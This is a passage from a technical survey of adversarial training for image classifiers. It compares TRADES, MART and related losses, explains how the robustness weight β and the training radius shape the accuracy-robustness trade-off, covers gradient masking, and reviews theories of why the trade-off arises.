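$$-\log q_y - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} q_k\Big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1 - p_y),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are again the predictions on the original image and on the perturbed one. The first two terms form what the paper calls a boosted cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the true class and also a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The factor $1 - p_y$ makes the KL term large for images that the network misclassifies and small for those it classifies confidently and correctly. It is a smooth replacement for a yes-or-no test of whether the prediction is right.

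For the three-class example, the boosted cross-entropy is 1.59. With $\beta = 5$, the KL term contributes $5 \times 0.15 \times 0.33 \approx 0.25$, a much smaller share than in TRADES.

MART has no separate natural loss. It adds a term to the adversarial training loss, whereas TRADES adds one to the ordinary training loss. The original image affects MART's training only through the KL term and the factor $1 - p_y$. Gradient descent also acts on that factor, which tends to raise $p_y$ somewhat, but this effect disappears when the predictions on the original and adversarial images agree.

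Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, combined features of both. Their natural loss is cross-entropy multiplied by $1 - p_y$, and their robust term is a KL divergence with a weight of 5. Before the divergence is computed, a second network shrinks the perturbation by a different factor at each pixel, so that the altered image is less likely to change its true class. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant at 8/255. Their attacks included 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy and PGD on a margin between logits.

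| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD on the cross-entropy | PGD on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.0% | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 82.8% | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| MART, β = 5 | 83.0% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 84.1% | 55.6% | 50.8% |

MART is a point ahead of adversarial training under the first attack and a point behind under the second. The method of Huang and colleagues also loses its lead of almost three points under the margin attack, although its natural accuracy is still about a point higher. Both losses seem to have made the cross-entropy less useful to the attacker without making the networks more robust. However, in the experiments of Robey and colleagues, which included a margin attack, MART was slightly more robust than PGD training but had lower natural accuracy.

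### What the attacks maximise

The methods differ in the attack as well as in the training loss.

| Method | What the robust term compares with the perturbed prediction | What the training attack maximises | Where the true label enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | the label | cross-entropy | attack and robust loss |
| Equal mixture (2014) | the label | cross-entropy, in one FGSM step | attack and both losses |
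| Weighted batches (2016) | the label | probability of the least likely class, in one step | both losses |
| Adversarial logit pairing | the label and the natural logits | cross-entropy, or on ImageNet the probability of a chosen wrong class | both losses, and the attack if it uses the cross-entropy |
| TRADES | the natural prediction | KL divergence | natural loss |
| MART | the label and the natural prediction | cross-entropy | attack, robust loss and the factor $1 - p_y$ |

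TRADES has two loss terms but is still a min-max problem, because the natural loss does not depend on the perturbation. The perturbation that maximises the KL divergence therefore also maximises the total loss. If it is the exact and only maximiser, Danskin's theorem justifies treating it as fixed when differentiating the loss with respect to the parameters. In MART and adversarial logit pairing, the attack maximises the cross-entropy or a similar target, but the defender's loss contains other terms that depend on the perturbation. Those problems are fully bi-level, and their usual updates ignore how the parameters affect the perturbation.

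All of these sums keep the inner maximum, and replacing it with something easier to compute can eliminate nearly all the gain in robustness. Stability training, an older method, penalises changes in the prediction much as TRADES does, but under random noise instead of an attack. In the TRADES paper's test on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had a natural accuracy of 94.64% and a robust accuracy of 0.15%.

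PGD comes much closer to the maximum than random noise does, but $\beta$ multiplies the remaining gap, as $\gamma$ does in an optimality penalty. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss by lowering the maximum or by making it harder for PGD to find. The uneven loss surfaces of the logit-pairing networks suggest that training does make the maximum harder to find in practice.

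## What the weight does to accuracy and robustness

When the weight β is zero, TRADES trains an ordinary classifier. As β grows, training increasingly favours networks that give the same prediction across each perturbation set, whether or not it is right. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* illustrates the two extremes with an example in which the most accurate classifier has no robustness.

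### The two extremes

The inputs follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Bands of width ε cover this interval, and their labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the bands exactly makes no natural errors, but every input lies within ε of a band with the opposite label, so the attacker can change every prediction. Another classifier, which predicts "positive" everywhere, is wrong on half of the inputs, and no perturbation changes its predictions.

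| | Follows the bands | Always positive |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

According to the TRADES paper, minimising its objective gives the classifier that follows the bands as β approaches zero and the constant classifier as β grows without limit. If β weights the errors themselves instead of smooth losses, the objective $R_{\text{nat}} + \beta R_{\text{bdy}}$ equals β for the first classifier and 1/2 for the constant one, so the constant classifier has the lower value once β exceeds 1/2.

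No compromise between the constant classifier and the classifier that follows the bands is strictly better than both. Assume an even number of bands, and pair each input in a negative band with the input exactly ε to its right, which is positive. A classifier that gives both inputs the same label is wrong about one of them, and one that labels both correctly has a decision boundary between them, so the attacker can change both predictions. Every classifier therefore satisfies $R_{\text{nat}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{bdy}} \ge \tfrac12$, so the constant classifier is optimal for every β above 1/2 and the classifier that follows the bands is optimal for every β below it.

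### Sweeps on image data

Image classifiers change more gradually as the weight varies. The TRADES paper varies β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255 and for a small convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. It measures robustness with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD on MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, under PGD | MNIST, natural | MNIST, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
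| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of natural accuracy as β increases. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, accuracy under PGD rises by 18.2 points and natural accuracy falls by 4.3, a gain of about 4.2 robust points for each natural point lost. That ratio drops to about 1.1 between β = 1 and β = 5, and from 3 to 5 alone it is below 0.5.

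On MNIST, accuracy under PGD rises by 4.6 points and natural accuracy falls by only 0.25. The paper suggests this is because the task is easier. The radius is also 0.1, compared with 0.3 in the paper's main MNIST experiments, which makes robustness easier to reach.

The paper also reports results for a much larger network, WRN-34-10, at two weights. At β = 1 it had 88.64% natural accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD. At β = 6 it had 84.92% and 56.61%, so it gained about two points of PGD accuracy for each point of natural accuracy it lost. The larger network at β = 6 beat the ResNet-18 at β = 5 by 3.2 points on natural accuracy and 6.0 points under PGD. No value of β in the sweep gives the ResNet-18 a comparable result, because changing β only moves a network along its own trade-off curve.

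A weak attack can reverse the ranking of two weights. Under the paper's version of the C&W attack, the large network's accuracy was 84.03% at β = 1 and 81.24% at β = 6. Both figures are close to the natural accuracies, so the attack failed on most images. The comparison therefore mainly reflects natural accuracy, which is higher at the smaller weight.

### Sweeps with AutoAttack

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reliable sweep of the weights developers usually consider. The team trained WRN-28-4, a mid-sized residual network, three times at each weight on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

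| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |

Increasing β from 3 to 6 raises accuracy under AutoAttack by two points and lowers natural accuracy by 0.7 points, although natural accuracy at β = 3 is uncertain because its standard deviation across runs was 1.8 points. Increasing β from 6 to 9 lowers natural accuracy by 1.8 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.35. The same step appears to gain 0.8 points under PGD, more than twice the gain under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD is more robust than TRADES at all three weights when tested with PGD, but less robust at β = 6 and β = 9 when tested with AutoAttack.

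Other losses with a robust weight show similar diminishing returns. *D2R* (2025) has two regularisation terms, and raising the weight of one from 0 to 30, with the other fixed at 1, lowered a WRN-34-10's natural accuracy from 88.35% to 85.87% and raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 52.80% to 53.87%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains against several kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, its average robust accuracy levelled off once the robust weight passed 8/9. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a larger weight still raised robust accuracy and had relatively little effect on natural accuracy, much as on MNIST.

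Many later papers that use TRADES set β to 6 for CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues do so in all their experiments, citing the recommendation of the method's developers. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark, instead fixes β at 1. It argues that tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which has no such weight, and that 1 is the usual baseline for objectives with a KL term.

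Setting β to 1 is not a neutral choice, although the concern about unequal tuning is fair. The KL divergence and the cross-entropy have no common scale, so equal weights don't give accuracy and robustness equal importance. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, accuracy under PGD is six points lower at β = 1 than at β = 5. A benchmark at β = 1 therefore tests TRADES near the end of its range that favours clean accuracy, and poor robust accuracy there is little evidence of how robust the method can be.

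### Negative weights on the natural loss

In the objective $L_{\text{nat}} + \beta L_{\text{rob}}$, the natural loss has a $1/(1+\beta)$ share of the total weight, and this share shrinks towards zero as β grows. Ye and colleagues made it negative. Their updates combine three gradients with coefficients that add up to one: the gradient on natural images, the gradient on adversarial images, and a second gradient on adversarial images after a small harmful change to the network's parameters. In one experiment, they fixed the natural coefficient and let the other two adapt.

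| Natural coefficient | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

Accuracy under PGD keeps rising as the natural coefficient falls below zero, but this table has no AutoAttack results. AutoAttack results are available for the full method, which chooses all three coefficients for each batch within a limit $R$ on their overall size, and they are less encouraging. A looser limit leads to more negative natural coefficients. As $R$ rose from 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy under PGD rose from 56.51% to 59.23%, but both of the measures that matter fell, AutoAttack accuracy from 51.25% to 49.96% and natural accuracy from 83.75% to 79.77%. A mildly negative coefficient may still be useful, since the $R = 0.8$ network also had negative coefficients and had the best AutoAttack accuracy of the three.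 It is unknown whether that network is more accurate under AutoAttack than one trained the same way without the natural gradient.

### Gradient masking at small weights

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial perturbations exist but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. Accuracy under PGD is then far above the true robust accuracy. The networks trained with logit pairing had this fault, and TRADES is similar to logit pairing because both penalise the difference between two predictions.

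Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, looked for masking on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as those in CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks at each setting, changing only the random seed. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. Square Attack has less information than PGD and should normally find fewer errors, so if it finds many more, that is strong evidence of masking.

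| β | Unstable runs, batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These runs used a learning rate of 0.1. At β = 3 and a batch size of 128, lowering the rate to 0.01 removed the problem. At β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every learning rate tested.

Two runs at β = 3 and a batch size of 256 show how misleading the result can be.

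| Run | Natural accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network's robust accuracy is at most 10.42%, about half that of the regular network. But it has higher accuracy on natural examples and under PGD, so a developer who checked only those two figures would choose it.

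Li and colleagues attribute the masking to overfitting to the training attack. Training can lower the KL term by making it hard for gradient steps to increase it. When a run became unstable, the gap between training accuracy on natural and attacked images suddenly shrank. In some epochs the network was more accurate on the attacked images than on the natural ones, as in catastrophic overfitting. In the run they examined batch by batch, the gradient of the KL term spiked when the instability began, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady.

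They also measured how far each attack was from a local maximum. For a perturbed image $x^k$, let $\ell$ be the attacker's loss. The measure is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \;(x + \delta - x^k)\cdot \nabla_x\, \ell(x^k),$$

which is the largest further increase in the loss that a linear approximation predicts within the perturbation set. It is near zero when the attack has converged and large when the attack has stopped at a point where the gradient still promises progress. FOSC rose sharply when masking began. In some runs it later fell back to almost zero and the network recovered without intervention, usually with a slight drop in natural training accuracy. This led Li and colleagues to propose adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

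It is less clear why small weights are riskier, since a larger β should, if anything, more strongly favour models whose adversarial perturbations are hard for PGD to find. One possible explanation is that a large weight also keeps predictions nearly constant around each image from early in training, which leaves a smoother loss surface on which PGD works well.

The instability matters for the older CIFAR-10 sweep because the TRADES paper measured robust accuracy with PGD alone and trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. Li and colleagues found that a dataset with fewer classes is less prone to masking, so the CIFAR-10 results may be sound. But if some runs at small β were masked, their true robust accuracy was lower than the table suggests, and raising β to 5 improved it by more. The sweep by Ye and colleagues shows no sign of severe masking, as the gap between PGD and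 AutoAttack stays at about three points from β = 3 to β = 9, but it does not cover the smaller weights.

### The weight as a slope

Suppose a developer plots every available network with natural error on the horizontal axis and boundary error on the vertical axis. Networks with the same value of $R_{\text{nat}} + \beta R_{\text{bdy}}$ lie on a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. The objective is smallest on the line closest to the origin that still contains a network. Increasing β flattens the lines and moves the minimum from networks with low natural error to networks with low boundary error.

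Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, trace the trade-off curve between natural and robust loss for a given architecture by minimising $(1-\xi)L_{\text{nat}} + \xi L_{\text{rob}}$ for many values of ξ between 0 and 1. Each exact solution lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network of that architecture is better on one loss without being worse on the other.

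When ξ is exactly 0 or 1, one of the losses has zero weight and cannot break ties in the other, such as the tie in robust error between the thresholds of 0.55 and 0.70 in the one-threshold example. Deng and colleagues therefore approximate these end points with values of ξ very close to 0 and 1.

Every solution lies on the frontier, but the frontier can contain networks that no weight selects. Consider three hypothetical networks.

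| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Objective, β = 0.30 | Objective, β = 0.43 | Objective, β = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.230 | 0.308 | 0.410 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.276 | 0.331 | 0.402 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.308 | 0.350 |

B is a reasonable compromise, with a lower boundary error than A and a lower natural error than C. But its objective is lower than A's only when β is above 0.56, and lower than C's only when β is below 0.29, so B never has the lowest objective of the three. As β rises, the option with the lowest objective changes from A to C at β = 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43. A developer who can accept a natural error of at most 0.15 would want B, and could get it by minimising the boundary error under that limit, but not by tuning β.

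On the plot, B lies above the straight line from A to C, in a dent in the frontier. At B's natural error of 0.15, the line has a boundary error of 0.37, compared with B's 0.42. A developer could reach that point on the line on average by using A for a random third of inputs and C for the rest. Losing access to B does no harm where such randomisation is acceptable, but it is a limitation for the many applications that need a single predictable network.

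In a sweep over β, a dent in the frontier appears only as a sudden jump between neighbouring weights. The CIFAR-10 sweep shows no obvious jump above β = 0.2, since natural accuracy changes by less than two points at each step. This is weak evidence that the frontier has no large dents, because training finds only approximate solutions and the TRADES objective does not contain the errors themselves.

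The second of these reasons also affects how to read β. Between β = 4 and β = 5, the network's natural error rises by 1.2 points and its boundary error falls by 1.6, so boundary error falls by about 1.3 points for each point of natural error added. If β weighted the errors directly, that fall would be between 1/5 and 1/4 of a point. Robust error is the sum of natural and boundary error, so a direct weight of 1 on the boundary error would minimise it, and a higher weight would sacrifice robust accuracy. TRADES can benefit from a much larger weight because the KL divergence is often far smaller than the error it represents. β = 6 therefore does not mean that the developer considers robustness six times as important as accuracy.

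### An exact curve for linear regression

If both losses are convex in the parameters, the frontier has no dents, and each point on it can be reached with some weight. Linear regression with squared error is one example. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives its frontier exactly for a learner with unlimited data and computing power.

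The features are independent normal variables, and the outcome is a linear function of them plus normal noise. The attacker can move the feature vector by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The strongest attack pushes the prediction away from the outcome by ε times the length of the coefficient vector. Smaller coefficients reduce this shift but fit unperturbed data less well.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best coefficients for any weight are the true ones multiplied by a common factor $c$. Let σ measure the noise and $V$ the length of the true coefficient vector, both scaled for the number of features. The two losses are then

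$$L_{\text{nat}} = \sigma^2 + (1-c)^2 V^2, \qquad L_{\text{rob}} = L_{\text{nat}} + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\, c V \sqrt{L_{\text{nat}}} + \varepsilon^2 c^2 V^2.$$

The second formula is the average of $(|r| + \varepsilon c V)^2$, where $r$ is the prediction error without an attack. The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is the ratio of the average absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable to its standard deviation.

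For σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5, minimising $L_{\text{nat}} + \beta L_{\text{rob}}$ gives the following values. The last column shows the radius at which ordinary adversarial training would produce the same coefficients.

| β | Factor $c$ | Natural loss | Robust loss | Equivalent training radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.92 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.81 | 0.29 |
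| 4 | 0.61 | 1.15 | 1.77 | 0.42 |
| no natural term | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 0.50 |

The first step reduces the robust loss by 0.13 and raises the natural loss by only about 0.01. The last step reduces the robust loss by about 0.01 and raises the natural loss by 0.08. This pattern is typical of smooth losses, because each loss is flat around its own minimum while the other is still falling at a steady rate. At either end of the curve, giving a little weight to the neglected loss therefore lowers it while hardly raising the other.

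*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern at the robust end for neural networks. In adversarial distillation, a small network learns from the predictions of a larger, robust one. A small weight on the term for natural images modestly raised natural accuracy with minimal loss of robustness, but a large weight substantially reduced robustness under both PGD and AutoAttack.

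The position of the curve depends on the data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the same construction for an attacker who shifts the data distribution, and plots how the curve moves with the number of features and the correlation between them.

### Changing the radius instead

Ordinary adversarial training has no β, but a developer can train at a smaller radius than the one used for testing. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the radius as the control for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A radius of zero gives non-adversarial training. With a large enough radius, the attacker can turn any input into any other, so the best classifier always predicts the most frequent label.

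Javanmard and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with unlimited data, every weight has a training radius that gives the same result. For example, to match β = 1 against an attacker with a radius of 0.5, the learner can drop the natural term and train at a radius of 0.29.

In the alternating-label example too, the training radius selects the same two classifiers as β and nothing in between. An attack can change the prediction for any input within the training radius of a boundary between two bands. Predicting the neighbouring label throughout a band removes two boundaries but misclassifies the whole band. With many bands, a learner that minimises the robust error therefore predicts each band's own label if the training radius is below about ε/4, and a constant label if it is larger.

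According to an approximation by Deng and colleagues for small radii, under smoothness conditions, the natural loss of the adversarially trained solution exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to the square of the radius. The regression example roughly follows this rule, since doubling the training radius from 0.14 to 0.29 multiplies the extra natural loss by about five.

The weight β and the training radius ε are not equivalent controls in general, and they differ most at the extremes. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be correct on every input and have no boundary error, so raising β at that ε does not have to reduce natural accuracy. Raising the radius eventually does, because the perturbation sets of different classes start to overlap. Lowering the training radius removes any direct penalty on perturbations between that radius and the test radius, whereas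 lowering β only weakens that penalty.

A developer can also change the radius for only some images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They selected the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify within a radius of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius. Reducing the training perturbations of these images to 0.8/255, or removing the perturbations, had almost no effect on the final robustness, and the reduced perturbations improved natural accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the remaining images greatly weakened robustness.

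One likely reason is that images so close to the decision boundary rarely become robust at 8/255 however the model is trained, so full-size perturbations distort the boundary around them with little gain in robustness. A lower β would also reduce this distortion, but it would weaken the robust term for all the other images, for which full perturbations were essential in the experiment.

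## Whether the trade-off comes from the data, the model or the loss

A training objective needs a weight only if natural accuracy and robustness conflict. If one network had both the lowest natural error and the lowest boundary error, it would minimise the objective for every positive β. The example with alternating bands shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but its label pattern is artificial, and researchers disagree about whether photographs behave the same way.

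### A conflict built into the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the trade-off is unavoidable. In its example, each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

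With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of the average to $-0.03y$, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

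No other combination of the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a natural accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$, then

$$A_{\text{rob}} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% natural accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The attack gives a positive example the weak features of a negative one, while its strong feature is usually +1. This combination also occurs naturally in 5% of negative examples. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must misclassify one to classify the other correctly. The factor of 19 arises because attacked positives show the combination 19 times as often as natural negatives do. More training data would not help, because the limit applies to every classifier.

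### How far apart the classes are

The construction works because the two classes overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether real image classes also overlap. For each image in four datasets, it measured the distance to the nearest training image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

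| Dataset | Usual radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes) leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

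If all possible members of different classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by choosing the nearest class. An image that moves by ε is still within ε of its own class and at least ε from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification and attribute it to current training methods.

The argument's weak point, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it generalises from the images in a dataset to all possible members of a class. If 50,000 examples were drawn at random from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, with $d = 10{,}000$, the closest two with opposite labels would be more than 4 apart, over 30 times 2ε. These data would pass the separation test by a wider margin than any of the four image datasets, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on them. Random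 points in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart, so the distances are weak evidence of whether the underlying classes overlap.

There is some direct evidence that classes overlap in photographs. For example, some attacked CIFAR-10 images in the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues no longer fitted their labels. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate the effect of uncertain labels. They spread each image's label probabilities evenly over its perturbation set, which makes the classes overlap more, and derive a limit of 67.49% on verified accuracy for CIFAR-10. The best verified accuracy in 2023 was 62.84%.

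This limit is probably too low. It does not depend on the type of classifier, and an exact verifier could prove every robust prediction, so the limit should also apply to robust accuracy. Yet the best networks reach 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a much larger radius than those at which verified accuracy comes near 63%. AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy, but it would have to miss many adversarial examples to explain the difference.

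### Whether robust classifiers must be more complex

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a given network may be too simple to represent it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example with $n$ features. Each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and the opposite value otherwise. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5.

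With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum matches the label 99.997% of the time. But the sum averages only about 800 in the direction of the label, and the attacker can shift it by 20,000. Rounding every feature to +1 or −1 before adding removes the perturbation, so the rounded sum is as accurate under attack as without one.

A linear classifier cannot round its inputs, so it faces a trade-off. Using one feature gives 51% natural and 51% robust accuracy. Adding up three features raises natural accuracy to 51.5% but lowers robust accuracy to 13%. The attacker can reduce the sum by 1.5, so the prediction stays correct only if all three features are correct.

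In Nakkiran's other example, the gap in complexity is exponential. One fragile feature reveals the label, but the attacker can erase that feature. The classifier must then compute the label from the remaining features with a function that takes exponential time. Nakkiran accepts that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests a milder version in which the function is too hard for networks of the size in use.

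Larger networks improve both natural and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that moving from a ResNet-18 to the much larger WRN-28-10 raised the natural accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 87.49%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 50.96%.

However, lack of capacity does not explain everything. Yang and colleagues report results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that imply about 93% accuracy under PGD on the training images, compared with 43.5% on the test images. The network could represent a function that was robust on most of its training images, but that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Nakkiran's argument could still apply if a rule that works on new images is more complex than one that memorises the perturbation sets around the 50,000 training images.

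### A theorem for classifiers of unlimited complexity

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, remove the limit on complexity. Their classifier can be any division of the input space into two classes. They compare the division with the lowest robust error at radius ε to the one with the lowest natural error, and bound the greatest distance $D$ between them within a bounded region:

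$$D \le C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{if the natural boundary may have corners}, \qquad D \le C_1\,\varepsilon \;\;\text{if it is smooth}.$$

The theorem assumes that the data have a positive density everywhere. It also assumes that, near the boundary, the difference between the densities of the two classes grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. An earlier bound was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which hardly shrinks with ε when there are thousands of features.

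The theorem is about the position of the boundary, which affects natural error. Labels close to the boundary are almost evenly split, so moving the boundary by a small distance $t$ adds natural error only in proportion to $t^2$.

This is difficult to apply to images because the version for finite data requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is about $10^{6900}$ images, ignoring constants. A small shift can also have a large effect. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, a typical input lies about $\eta$ from the boundary of the averaging classifier, so a shift of $2\eta$ can change nearly every prediction. Their bound holds for every kind of classifier, so a more flexible model would not avoid the conflict, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a conflict for linear classifiers.

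### Too few training images

Adversarial training can reduce natural accuracy even when a perfect solution exists and the model is flexible enough to represent it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows this with linear regression. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Many coefficient vectors fit it, and the learner picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a correctly labelled input, (1, 1, 0), changes the shortest vector that fits the data to (0.5, 0.5, 1).

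The extra example halves the error in the first coefficient but creates an error of 0.5 in the second. The average squared prediction error falls from 1 to 0.5 if both features have a variance of 1, but rises from 1 to 2.75 if the second feature has a variance of 10 instead. Correct data make the model worse in the second case because there are too few examples to determine all the coefficients, and the problem disappears once the training inputs cover every direction.

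This explanation predicts that the drop in natural accuracy shrinks as the dataset grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training improved natural accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only on larger training sets. The two findings are compatible if the drop first grows with dataset size and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which this happens for weak attackers, but for strong attackers the trade-off persists even with unlimited data.

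Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing information. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label extra images, and then trains a robust network on all the images. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this method has no higher natural error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its natural error. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and 20-step PGD at 8/255.

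| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD training, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both accuracies rise with the extra images, but PGD training is still less accurate on natural images than ordinary training. The gap is 7.9 points without the extra images and 4.6 points with them. The figures for PGD training without extra images are the ones Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gain.

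The network that Bartoldson and colleagues later trained on 300 million synthetic images is more accurate on natural images than any robust network in the table, and its robust accuracy is over ten points higher, even under the stronger AutoAttack. Such a large improvement in both measures from more data and a larger network means that most of the trade-off seen in 2017 did not come from the images themselves. The remaining six-point gap in natural accuracy between this network and the best ordinary classifier could still have any of the proposed causes. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasises the amount of training data, and argues that robust classifiers that generalise well are hard to learn.

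Better generalisation can help without extra data. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES with β = 6. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD attack rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, and natural accuracy rose from 84.46% to 84.69%. With PGD training, however, dropout raised natural accuracy but did not improve robustness.

### The hardest images

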